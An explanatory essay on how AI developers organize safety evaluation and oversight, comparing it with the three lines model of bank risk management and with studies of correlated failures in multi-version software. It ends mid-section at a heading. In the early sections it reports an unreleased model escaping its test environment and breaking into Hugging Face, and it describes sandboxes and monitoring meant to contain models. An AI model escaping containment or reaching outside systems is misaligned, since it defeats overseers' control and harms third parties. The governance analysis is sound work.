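# Independent or integrated: how AI developers organize safety work, and the three lines model of risk management

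## Who builds, who checks and who decides in an AI company

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known of these frontier developers, and each employs people to find, reduce or report the risks of its own systems. Any group with that job is a safety function. Some safety functions belong to the teams that build the models and share their managers and deadlines, while others are separate and report to someone else. Banks and airlines had to decide how closely checkers should work with the people they check long before AI companies did. The choice matters in AI because the company that trains a model usually also runs the main safety tests on it and then decides whether to release it.

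### From training to release

Researchers and engineers first train a model on a very large body of text, from which it picks up language and general knowledge. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system strengthens the behavior that did well. According to OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company keeps the model in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) during this research stage. Once OpenAI deploys the model internally, it tests the model's alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend) and watches its behavior closely. Public release calls for additional protection against large-scale misuse.

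A model can do damage before release. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

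OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a fairly detailed procedure for the steps between training and release. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, so the details may change.

The procedure starts with model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI concentrates on biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. Its biology evaluations cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and measure how useful the model's information would be at each. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a refusal would hide an ability that a determined attacker might bring out. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding ways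 to get better performance from a model.

The testers then compare the results with thresholds the company set beforehand. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the whole engineering process without a human. Automated tests come first. If the results are unclear, the company can add slower work such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Research leaders for each of the three areas lead the work on these abilities and report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to a spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

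If the model crosses a threshold, it needs safeguards, which are measures that make harm less likely given what the model is able to do. To guard against malicious users, engineers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (small models that scan inputs and outputs and block some of them), or restrict access to customers the company has vetted. To guard against a model that itself behaves badly, engineers can cut off its internet access or have a second AI system watch what it does. Safeguards cost money and take time. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and staff must stop a flagged process unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

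OpenAI presents this information in two reports to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The Capabilities Report gives the test results. The Safeguards Report lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. Its role is advisory, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. They may do so without the group's participation. The board of directors can reverse the decision.

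OpenAI followed part of this sequence with its Astra model. In August 2026 the company found that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and paused work on it. After more evaluations, it confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model, if it has the right tools, needs no step-by-step human direction to discover security holes nobody knew about and work out how to attack through them, even in many systems with strong defenses. Astra was the first model the company placed at that level, and the designation required stronger safeguards.

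OpenAI set the thresholds and the procedure itself, in a type of document called a safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The features that recur across companies include timetables for evaluations and a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the protections are ready. Anthropic's counterpart is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, under which it publishes Risk Reports and aims to have outside parties review them.

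Developers can and do rewrite these policies. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. In some places, the law now sets minimum requirements. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet a California statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its threshold for a severe risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

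### Four jobs that share the name "safety"

Journalists and companies use the phrase "the safety team" for at least four jobs. The risk that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon is a useful example for telling them apart.

Some staff do engineering work that makes the AI system safer. They filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or build classifiers that block harmful answers before the user sees them.

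Measuring the dangers is a different job. Evaluators try to establish how much help the novice would actually get, and their findings can be unwelcome, especially a few days before a launch.

Somebody also has to manage risk across the company. This work includes deciding which dangers the evaluators should test for, where the threshold lies, who must act when a model crosses it, and how much remaining risk is tolerable. It also includes responding to incidents and keeping the company within the law. Many people share this work. At OpenAI, for example, those who may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework include the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel.

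The fourth job is to audit whether all of this works. An auditor asks whether the evaluators ran the tests that the framework requires, whether those tests reflect how the model really behaves, whether the results reached the people who made the decision, and whether the classifiers were switched on. The audit provides assurance, which Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* as evidence-backed statements that a company's governance, risk management and controls are effective. They observe that developers already hire outside organizations to test particular abilities and safeguards, and obtain information security certificates, but they find little evidence that anyone provides assurance about how a developer governs risk as a whole.

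Companies sometimes review their own conduct. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed several lapses, including finishing one round of evaluations three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The disclosure is to the company's credit, but a one-off review differs from internal audit, which is a permanent unit, independent of management, that tells the board whether risk management works.

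A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows the confusion that can arise when one label covers several jobs. The team assessed catastrophic risks and also designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, which OpenAI denied. Constantin points out that both accounts describe the same arrangement, in which senior staff within existing teams are each responsible for a subject, such as biology or cybersecurity. Whether that means the team was disbanded is partly a question of wording. It is more useful to ask who now runs the biological tests, who builds the protections, and whether anybody still compares the risks across subjects.

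### What a board can know

A board of directors oversees a company, typically appoints its chief executive and can dismiss them. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the board answers to the company's stakeholders, delegates the running of the business to management and receives management's reports. Directors often serve part-time and have careers elsewhere. When OpenAI announced in 2024 that its board's safety committee would become an independent oversight body, the chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the chief executive of the website Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony.

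Directors who oversee safety do not run evaluations themselves, so they rely on what others tell them. Under OpenAI's *update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the board's safety committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The executives who decide on a release therefore also describe its dangers to the directors who could stop it. The directors' power to reverse a decision is of little use if the briefing omits the facts that would lead them to use it. The committee can demand further reports, which helps when a director already suspects a problem.

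Other channels can make a board less dependent on the executives. At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern about a breach of the framework, and employees may ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendations. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, elects some of the company's directors. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer. The EU code, as Gomez and colleagues explain, requires companies that sign it to assess their own risk management processes and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code doesn't specify who makes the assessment, and if the managers responsible for those processes do, the board remains about as dependent on management as before.

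### Two worries

Suppose the person who measures a model's biological risk reports to the manager who has spent six months training it. A bad result delays the launch, and that manager also decides the evaluator's pay and next project. The evaluator may soften the finding, hold it back for another round of tests, or stay silent, even if nobody orders it. Schuett relays a milder version of this complaint from critics of risk management in finance, who say that risk staff who work too closely with profit-seekers can come to share their appetite for risk. The concern also applies to senior committees. OpenAI's leadership receives advice from the Safety Advisory Group, but it also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. This is not evidence that any member has kept quiet.

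An evaluator in a separate department, with its own budget and its own line to the board, can speak freely but learns about the model largely from what the builders send over. Schuett, drawing on research on financial firms, notes that the evaluator may not realize how selective that information is. If the department first sees the model when it is nearly finished, the builders have already spent the money and fixed the design, and the remaining option is to put filters around the model. Critics call this bolted-on safety, and some of them cite Conway's law, a programmer's observation from 1968 that a system's design copies the communication structure of the organization that made it. A check that begins at the release decision would also have missed the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing.

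Both worries may be justified, though for different kinds of work. People outside the team that trains a model would find it hard to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. But if that team audited itself, it would reassure very few outsiders. It is harder to say whether measuring dangers and managing risk across the company belong inside or outside the team, because both depend on close knowledge of the model and can produce findings that its builders would not welcome.

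## The three lines model and what each line does

The three lines model is a standard way for banks to organize work that needs both closeness to the business and some distance from it. The people who run the business manage its risks, specialists within management advise and challenge them, and internal auditors examine the work of both groups. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association that also sets internal auditing standards. The IIA first published its version in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and rewrote it in July 2020. The definitions below come from the 2020 text.

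### Four parties and three lines

The governing body, usually the board of directors in a company, decides how much risk the organization should take and leaves the work to management, including managing risk. Internal audit checks that work. Outside assurance providers, such as external auditors, add checks required by law or requested by the board or management.

The three lines are roles within this arrangement. First-line roles are closest to delivering products and services to clients, and the people in them are responsible for the risks that come with the work. The IIA also counts support staff, such as human resources and building services, as first line. People in second-line roles, who might include compliance officers or information security specialists, provide expertise and support on risk, monitor it, and challenge how it is managed. The third line is internal audit, which gives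 independent assurance and advice on whether governance and risk management are adequate and effective.

The IIA explains in a footnote that the lines describe what people do, whichever department they sit in, and that all the roles operate at the same time. The word "line" is a bit misleading because it suggests that a problem passes from one line to the next, with each catching what the last one missed. Since the lines are roles, the board would logically be one too, but the IIA left it without a number to avoid confusion.

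### A trader exceeds a limit

Suppose a bank's board has decided how much the bank can afford to lose in a bad market, and management has turned that decision into a limit for each trading desk. The bond desk may hold positions that would lose up to $20 million on a very bad day. Risk staff helped work out the figure, so the second line has acted before anything goes wrong. One afternoon a trader buys more bonds than usual, which raises the desk's potential loss to $26 million.

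The trader and the head of the desk have to deal with this themselves, even if nobody from the risk department calls, because they own the risk. The trading system flags the breach, and the desk head either tells the trader to sell until the desk is back under $20 million or asks for a temporary increase. The desk head also has to find out why the system let the purchase through. In *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), the IIA makes operational managers responsible for running controls day to day and correcting them when they fail.

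Meanwhile, a risk analyst outside the desk calculates the exposure from the bank's trade records rather than the desk's own figure, and sees the same breach. The analyst asks the desk head to explain it, checks the next morning that the position has shrunk, and includes the breach in a report to the chief risk officer. If this is the desk's fourth breach in a month, the analyst should also ask whether the desk is in practice working to a higher limit than management approved. The IIA's 2013 list of second-line tasks includes spotting such shifts in a company's appetite for risk. The risk department may also change the control, for example by having the trading system block any purchase that would break the limit.

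Internal audit probably doesn't get involved until some months later, when auditors follow a board-approved plan to trace each of the year's breaches from the trade record to the alert, the desk head's response and the risk department's report. They might find that the desk broke its limit 12 times but the risk department recorded only nine of the breaches, because its software left out one type of bond. This finding concerns the second line as much as the first. The auditors report it to the board's audit committee and to management, which has to get the software fixed. The auditors don't fix it themselves or set a new limit, because they would then have to audit their own work.

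The bank's regulator or external auditor may look at some of the same records. The IIA cautioned in 2013 that such outsiders generally gather less risk information than the three internal lines do, because their missions are narrower.

### Who reports to whom

Management reports to the board on results and risk, usually through the chief executive. A company may also give its chief risk officer or chief compliance officer a direct line to the board, and some regulators require one.

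The head of internal audit, whom the IIA calls the chief audit executive, answers primarily to the board. The board hires and fires the executive, approves and funds the audit plan, and can meet with the executive without management present. A senior manager may still handle administrative matters. In the IIA's diagram, management has no authority over internal audit, and the arrow between them stands for communication and collaboration. The auditors are supposed to talk regularly to the people they audit, because they would otherwise understand little of the business.

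These arrangements rest on six principles, which the IIA sets out roughly as follows:

1. Governance: an organization needs structures that make the board accountable to stakeholders, allow management to act (including on risk), and provide assurance and advice from an independent internal audit function.
2. The governing body: the board makes sure those structures exist, delegates responsibility and resources to management, and establishes and oversees internal audit.
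3. Management: both first- and second-line roles belong to management, which may blend or separate them. Responsibility for managing risk remains part of the first line.
4. The third line's role: internal audit gives assurance and advice on governance and risk management, and may take account of assurance from others.
5. The third line's independence: internal audit answers to the board, has unrestricted access to the people, resources and data it needs, and plans and carries out its work without interference.
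6. Value: people in all the roles work together in the interests of stakeholders, and coordinate so that decision-makers have reliable information about risk.

### What the IIA changed

Most of this was already in the 2013 version. The largest change is that, under the third principle of the 2020 text, blending the first and second lines is an ordinary choice, and a team or even one person can hold both kinds of role. In 2013 the IIA held that risk management is normally strongest with three separate and clearly identified lines. It accepted combining lines in exceptional situations, especially in small organizations, and advised companies that gave two roles to one person or department to consider splitting them later.

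The IIA also dropped "defense" from the name, reasoning that organizations succeed partly by taking risks. In *Explained* (2020), the Chartered IIA, the auditors' professional body in the UK and Ireland, says the new version also removed an ambiguous layer of "senior management" between internal audit and the board.

The freedom to blend the first two lines is useful to small companies, which may not have enough staff for a separate risk department. Banks have less of this freedom because financial regulators require a clear division between the two lines, as the Chartered IIA notes. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that the model had failed in banks partly because the lines were blurred, according to the Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit*.

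Practitioners still disagree about how much blending is wise. Some firms create in-between roles, called names such as "1B" or "1.5". The Financial Markets Standards Board, in its *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), urged caution because such roles can fragment responsibility and duplicate work. *The Three Lines Intertwined*, an article in the IIA's magazine *Internal Auditor*, is more favorable to blending. It reports that second-line staff now work inside operations, making controls more responsive and encouraging the business to own its risks. The 2020 model is compatible with either view, so following it doesn't settle whether an AI developer's evaluators should sit with the builders.

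Internal audit does not have the same freedom. Under the 2020 text, auditors may not make management decisions or give assurance on any activity they run or have recently run. If the head of audit also runs legal compliance, the board must find a qualified third party to examine compliance.

The IIA replaced the 2020 text on July 8, 2026, as it announced in its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure is the same and that most of the new material concerns accountability, independence and coordination. The IIA now addresses the text mainly to boards, and it still requires safeguards when a chief audit executive takes on second-line duties.

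The new definition of the second line has drawn criticism for its breadth. Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, prefers it to the older language about oversight because he thinks risk staff exist to help managers decide well. But he points out that finance departments, senior managers and even production supervisors also provide expertise and challenge on risk, and asks whether it is still clear who belongs in the second line. An information security team, for example, both runs controls and advises others on theirs. Marks would have preferred to reserve the second line for people who provide assurance and report to management.

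### The second line belongs to management

The second line can be independent from the first and still be part of management. NOBA's *1st line of defence*, for instance, describes the bank's risk control and compliance functions as independent from the first line. When banks describe their risk departments this way, they encourage people to misread the model as a scale of independence, with the second line in the middle.

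According to the IIA, a company can give second-line staff some independence from the first line, and even from the most senior executives, by having them answer primarily to the board. But the IIA says these staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge are an integral part of management's decisions. The IIA made the same point in the 2013 version, writing that second-line functions may step in to modify controls and so cannot offer the board a truly independent analysis of them.

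Suppose the bond desk in the example asks for a permanent limit of $30 million, and the chief executive approves it over the chief risk officer's objection. If the risk officer has a direct line to the board, the directors will at least hear about the objection, and the chief executive may find it harder to punish the officer for raising it. These protections are real, but the officer's department helped set the original limit and design the alerts, and perhaps approved earlier exceptions. If the directors asked the officer whether the bank's whole system of limits works, the officer would be judging work that is partly their own. The Chartered IIA's *New lines* (2020) also gives the example of a chief risk officer who reports to the board but remains within management.

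The second line's reports are still useful to the board. The IIA considers reports from the first two lines valuable assurance because they draw on direct experience and expertise. The only distinction it makes is that internal audit's assurance is the most objective.

The same distinction would apply in an AI company. Evaluators who recommend safeguards or advise on whether to release a model take part in management's decisions, even if they have their own department and can report directly to the board. The board would need someone else to tell it whether the evaluations and safeguards work as a system.

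### Uncertain origins and wide adoption

Nobody is sure where the model came from. Schuett mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. In 1999 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, suggested a similar approach to overseeing risk. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, either in a report by the UK Financial Services Authority or in a paper by Roman Kräussl. The practice seems to be older than the name's appearance in print, since the Authority observed in its report that many firms had already adopted a "three lines of defence" approach, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) by the risk software company Protecht.

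The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which widespread failures of risk management had contributed to. Regulators began to focus more on chief risk officers and board risk committees, and started recommending the three lines. According to Schuett, many risk professionals first heard of the model in these years. In 2010, European associations of risk managers and internal auditors published a diagram of it, which the IIA adapted for its 2013 paper.

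Some countries now require banks to use the three lines model. Under the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Senior Management* (2014), part of its rulebook, licensed firms must be able to show that their three lines work satisfactorily. The Central Bank of the UAE requires banks to build the model into their management of operational risk.

This is more than the IIA seems to have intended. Marks recalls IIA leaders telling him that the 2013 version was meant to explain internal audit and its relationships with management and others, not to serve as a governance framework for organizations to adopt. The worry that the explanation would be treated as a rule has persisted. The Society for Corporate Governance, an association of corporate secretaries and company lawyers, asked the IIA in its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026) to make clear that the model is neither a governance standard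 nor an auditing checklist.

Two surveys suggest wide adoption of the three lines model. In a survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, which Huibers reported in 2015, 75% of 14,518 respondents said their organization followed the model as the IIA had set it out. In 2021, Bantleon and colleagues surveyed 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and 88% said they had implemented it. Among financial institutions, the figure was 96%.

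Both percentages likely overstate how common the model is among companies in general. As Schuett notes, the 2015 figure leaves out respondents who were unfamiliar with the model, and their organizations were presumably less likely to follow it. Both surveys also went to internal auditors, who make up the model's third line, so companies without any had little chance of appearing in the results.

The surveys are decent evidence that auditors, above all in finance, recognize the model as a description of their own companies. But an auditor could truthfully report that the company has all three lines even if its risk department has never stopped a trade. To learn whether second-line staff challenge anyone, a researcher would need to look at something like records of limit breaches and what happened after each one.

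When Schuett looked in 2022, technology companies had not followed banks in adopting the three lines model. He found no mention of it in the big companies' securities filings, although these companies all seemed to have internal audit functions. He also found no public sign that the smaller AI research labs of the time had adopted it.

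## What it means for a safety team to be independent

A safety team is organizationally independent to the degree that its reporting line, pay, budget, access and authority lie outside the control of the people whose work it checks. A company can grant some of these kinds of independence and withhold others, so calling a team "independent" is not very informative without saying in which respects. Independence also has a statistical sense, in which two checks are independent if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. Only organizational independence shows up on an organization chart, and a team can have either kind without the other.

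### The parts of organizational independence

The reporting line determines who hears a finding first and who could suppress it. Someone who checks others' work can have two reporting lines, as when the head of internal audit reports to the board and, for administrative matters, to a senior manager. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) give the example of an audit head who reports to the chief financial officer and must audit the treasury department that officer runs. A safety lead who briefs the board on test results but needs the head of research to approve every new hire would be in a similar position.

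Control over pay and dismissal can affect a safety team's independence even if nobody ever mentions it. Internal auditors have only partial protection. The board must authorize the appointment and removal of the audit head, but senior management handles the audit head's performance review and pay, with input from the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors also warns against basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit, and lists investments among the financial ties that can create a conflict of interest. An evaluator who holds a lot of company stock may gain from a successful launch regardless of who sets their pay.

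A safety team also needs money, staff and computing power. Internal audit standards treat a budget cut that prevents auditors from doing their job as a possible loss of independence. A head of research who allocates computing power could prevent a safety team from doing its job without cutting its budget, by leaving its evaluations in the queue until the week of the launch.

Management can also interfere with a check by answering requests slowly or restricting access to records and people. For an AI evaluator, the important items would include the version of the model that almost never refuses, the training records, and the results of any tests the builders ran but left out of their report.

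Some safety teams can veto a release, while others can only advise. A veto is valuable, but a team that uses one takes part in management's decisions, as a bank's second line does, and so is less independent in the auditors' sense. Someone else therefore has to audit how the team uses its veto.

There is little evidence on how much each part matters. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (2010), Norman, Rose and Rose observed that nobody had systematically investigated the supposed benefits of having auditors report directly to the board's audit committee. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground* (2018), Hoos, Messier and colleagues gave 79 experienced internal auditors a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a large investment. They told some of the auditors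 to imagine a company that uses its audit department as a stepping stone into management. In this group, auditors who reported to management assessed the risks more in line with management's wishes than those who reported to the committee. When audit was not a stepping stone, the reporting line made no significant difference.

If the same holds in AI companies, reporting directly to the board would help most where evaluators hope to move to the research team next. But this is a single experiment with an invented case, and it is hard to explain why the auditors gave more favorable recommendations to the audit committee than to management.

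### Objectivity, competence and distance

People often confuse independence with objectivity, which the Institute of Internal Auditors defines as "an unbiased mental attitude". Independence is a feature of someone's position, and a company can write it into a charter or a contract. It makes objective judgment easier but doesn't guarantee it.

People's judgment can be biased even when no boss threatens them. In an experiment reported in *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity*, auditors advised on the sale of a company and estimated the likelihood that its inventory had become obsolete. The internal auditors gave a higher estimate when advising the buyer, who would want a lower price, than when advising the seller. The external auditors' estimates did not depend on whom they advised.

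A safety team's competence is separate from its independence. An evaluator who doesn't know how to draw out a model's abilities may honestly report that the model is harmless. Anthropic's review of its first year under its safety policy found that staff had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out those abilities, a problem that a new reporting line would not have fixed.

Distance is probably the least useful of these notions of independence. A safety team can work in another city, under a vice president who has never met the people building the models, and still depend on the head of research for its budget. An auditor who works beside the people they audit for months can still be independent, as long as those people don't control the auditor's job or what the auditor sees.

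### Three invented cases

In the first company, the safety team reports to the head of research and can veto releases. The head of research can't overrule a veto but can replace the team's leader, deny the team computing power, or schedule its tests too late to find much. Every veto also annoys the head of research, who writes the leader's performance review. The team has authority and probably excellent access, and it may do a lot of good, but it is not very independent. The easiest fix would be a rule that only the board can remove the leader or change the veto.

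In the second company, the safety team reports to the board, which also sets its pay and budget. The team cannot use the model and relies on summaries that the research department prepares. It therefore lacks an essential part of independence as defined above, because the people it checks control what it knows, even though it looks far more independent on an organization chart than the team with the veto. The board may be worse off than with no safety team if the directors take the team's silence as good news. The team needs access to the model and the logs, and permission to question the engineers, more than it needs a veto.

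The third case is harder to fit to the definition. An engineer designs an alert that pauses a training run when the model tries to leave its sandbox. Six months later, the engineer joins internal audit and has to review the alert. The auditor now reports to the board, has full access and has no obligations to the research department, and so meets every condition for organizational independence. The review is still a bad idea because the auditor would be judging their own work.

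People who assess their own work face a self-review problem. The Institute of Internal Auditors presumes that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months, and notes that they may appear to lack it for longer. Giving advice can also impair objectivity. If an audit department advised on an activity, the head of audit must confirm that this doesn't impair objectivity before the department audits it, and must choose the staff accordingly.

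Pride is only part of the reason engineers may audit their own work poorly. An engineer who never imagined that a model might leave the sandbox through a software update would not have built an alert to catch it, and would not think to test for it as an auditor. Even an honest auditor would tend to miss in the review whatever they missed in the design. Two people who have never met can also overlook the same risk.

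### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose two teams search a model for flaws and each misses 10% of them. If their errors are statistically independent, the second team misses 10% of the flaws that got past the first, so only 1% of all flaws get past both. This is the usual reason for adding a second check.

The calculation changes if the teams tend to miss the same things. Let p be the share of flaws that each team misses, and let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both teams miss exactly the same flaws. The share that both miss is

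p² + r·p(1 − p)

If the two teams' misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be p². Their tendency to miss the same flaws adds r × p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the largest possible excess over p² and r is the fraction of it that actually occurs. If each team misses 10% of flaws (p = 0.1) and r = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. Once the first team has missed a flaw, the second therefore has a 55% chance of missing it too.

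| Correlation (r) | Both miss, if each team misses 10% | Both miss, if each team misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation between two teams' misses increases their joint miss rate by a larger factor when each team misses less. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate of two teams that each miss 10%, but multiplies it by about eleven for two teams that each miss 1%. Correlation is also hard to rule out. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

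The teams' misses can be correlated even if the teams never talk to each other, because some cases are harder than others for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee showed this in 1985 with a model that *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes as the first major breakthrough in the mathematics of the subject.

Suppose 90% of flaws are easy to find and each of two teams misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each team misses 55% of those. Each team then misses 10% of all flaws. Even if neither team influences the other, both miss the same flaw 3.25% of the time, more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were statistically independent, because both are more likely to miss the hard flaws. This effect grows as the flaws vary more in difficulty.

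### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers had hoped to build very reliable systems by combining programs whose errors were independent. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

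Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random test cases and compared the 241 values in each answer with those of a reference program they trusted.

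The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, while independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so in only about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and an Irvine program, written on the other side of the country, failed in all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would have been expected to share less than one.

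The students had made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but fails when a computer rounds its numbers. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs, and they did not think the specification was the cause.

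### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They called the programming process casual, pointed out that students had written the programs as a class project, and said that they had found very few identical faults in their own experiments at UCLA, which used stricter procedures.

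Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but never tested whether its programs failed on the same inputs. Programs with different faults can still fail together, as many of Knight and Leveson's had. The UCLA group had also used students. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether programs written by separate authors fail independently.

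It is less clear how far the result extends to other programs, as they said themselves in 1986. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, raised perhaps the best objection, that the missile program was an unusually bad case. It contains many steps that output "true" if any one of their inputs is true, so an error in one input shows only when all the others are false. Because every version receives the same radar data, hidden errors tend to surface in all of them at once. Bishop's analysis indicated that this effect alone could raise joint failures to ten or even a hundred times the rate expected if the versions failed independently.

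Joint failures still occurred in programs without this feature. In the NASA study, a majority vote among three versions reduced the failure rate only about fourfold compared with a single version. A later flight-control experiment with a more disciplined process achieved about a 13-fold improvement.

By 2001 the general view was that a second or third version of a program helps, but less than it would if the versions failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, considered the assumption of independence untenable and found no agreement on the size of the benefit. Salako and Strigini (2013) still described the experimental evidence as limited and hard to generalize, especially to highly reliable systems.

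### AI programmers make the same mistakes too

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The 23 models, working in three programming languages, produced 48 programs that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the AI systems made the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Switching to another company's system or another programming language often made no difference.

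Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues regard as strong evidence for the method. But the average is a little misleading, because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the 387, and any two decent programs can outvote it. Near the bad end of the range, at the 95th percentile, voting only cut the failures from 429 to 419. Voting therefore gave good protection against one incompetent version but almost none against a mistake that many versions shared.

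Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same across 224 programming problems and 12 language models. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. A developer that has one AI model check another's work should probably expect a similar shortfall, and a larger one if the two are copies of the same model.

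### Separate teams with the same tests

These experiments studied programs, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation between the failures of two safety teams. But the causes of joint failure in the experiments have obvious counterparts in an AI company. One cause is a shared specification. In a nuclear reactor experiment that Bishop reviews, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults that the researchers originally found, but 10 of the 18 that survived testing. Testing had removed most of the individual mistakes but few of the shared ones. An AI company's safety framework does a similar job, because it sets out which dangers everyone should look for. If it leaves one out, a second team that follows it will probably miss that danger too.

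Shared tests and data have a similar effect. If a model's builders and a separate evaluation team both measure biological risk with the same written questions, and use the same AI model to grade the answers, neither will find out if a novice would get much more help by uploading photographs of a failed experiment. The correlation between their misses is close to 1, so the second team adds almost nothing to what the company knows about the model, even if it reports directly to the board.

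New questions would help somewhat. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* mentions, citing 2024 work by Weidinger and colleagues, that a separate team may test a model before release with prompts the development team has never seen. This catches a model that does well only because its builders tuned it to the familiar test. It doesn't reveal the problem with the photographs if the new prompts are also written questions.

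A different method would probably help more. Littlewood and Miller refined the 1985 theory in 1989, and according to Bishop they showed that two checks can do even better than independent ones if the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other. A team that watches novices use the model in a laboratory will also make mistakes, but they are less likely to be the same ones as those of a team that grades written answers.

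A second team that only repeats the first team's tests can still expose dangers that the builders would rather not report, because it will find them too and can tell the board. For this purpose, it needs its own access to the model and its own reporting line to the board, but it can use the same tests.

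## The argument that builders should not check their own work

The case for separating checkers from builders rests on four premises:

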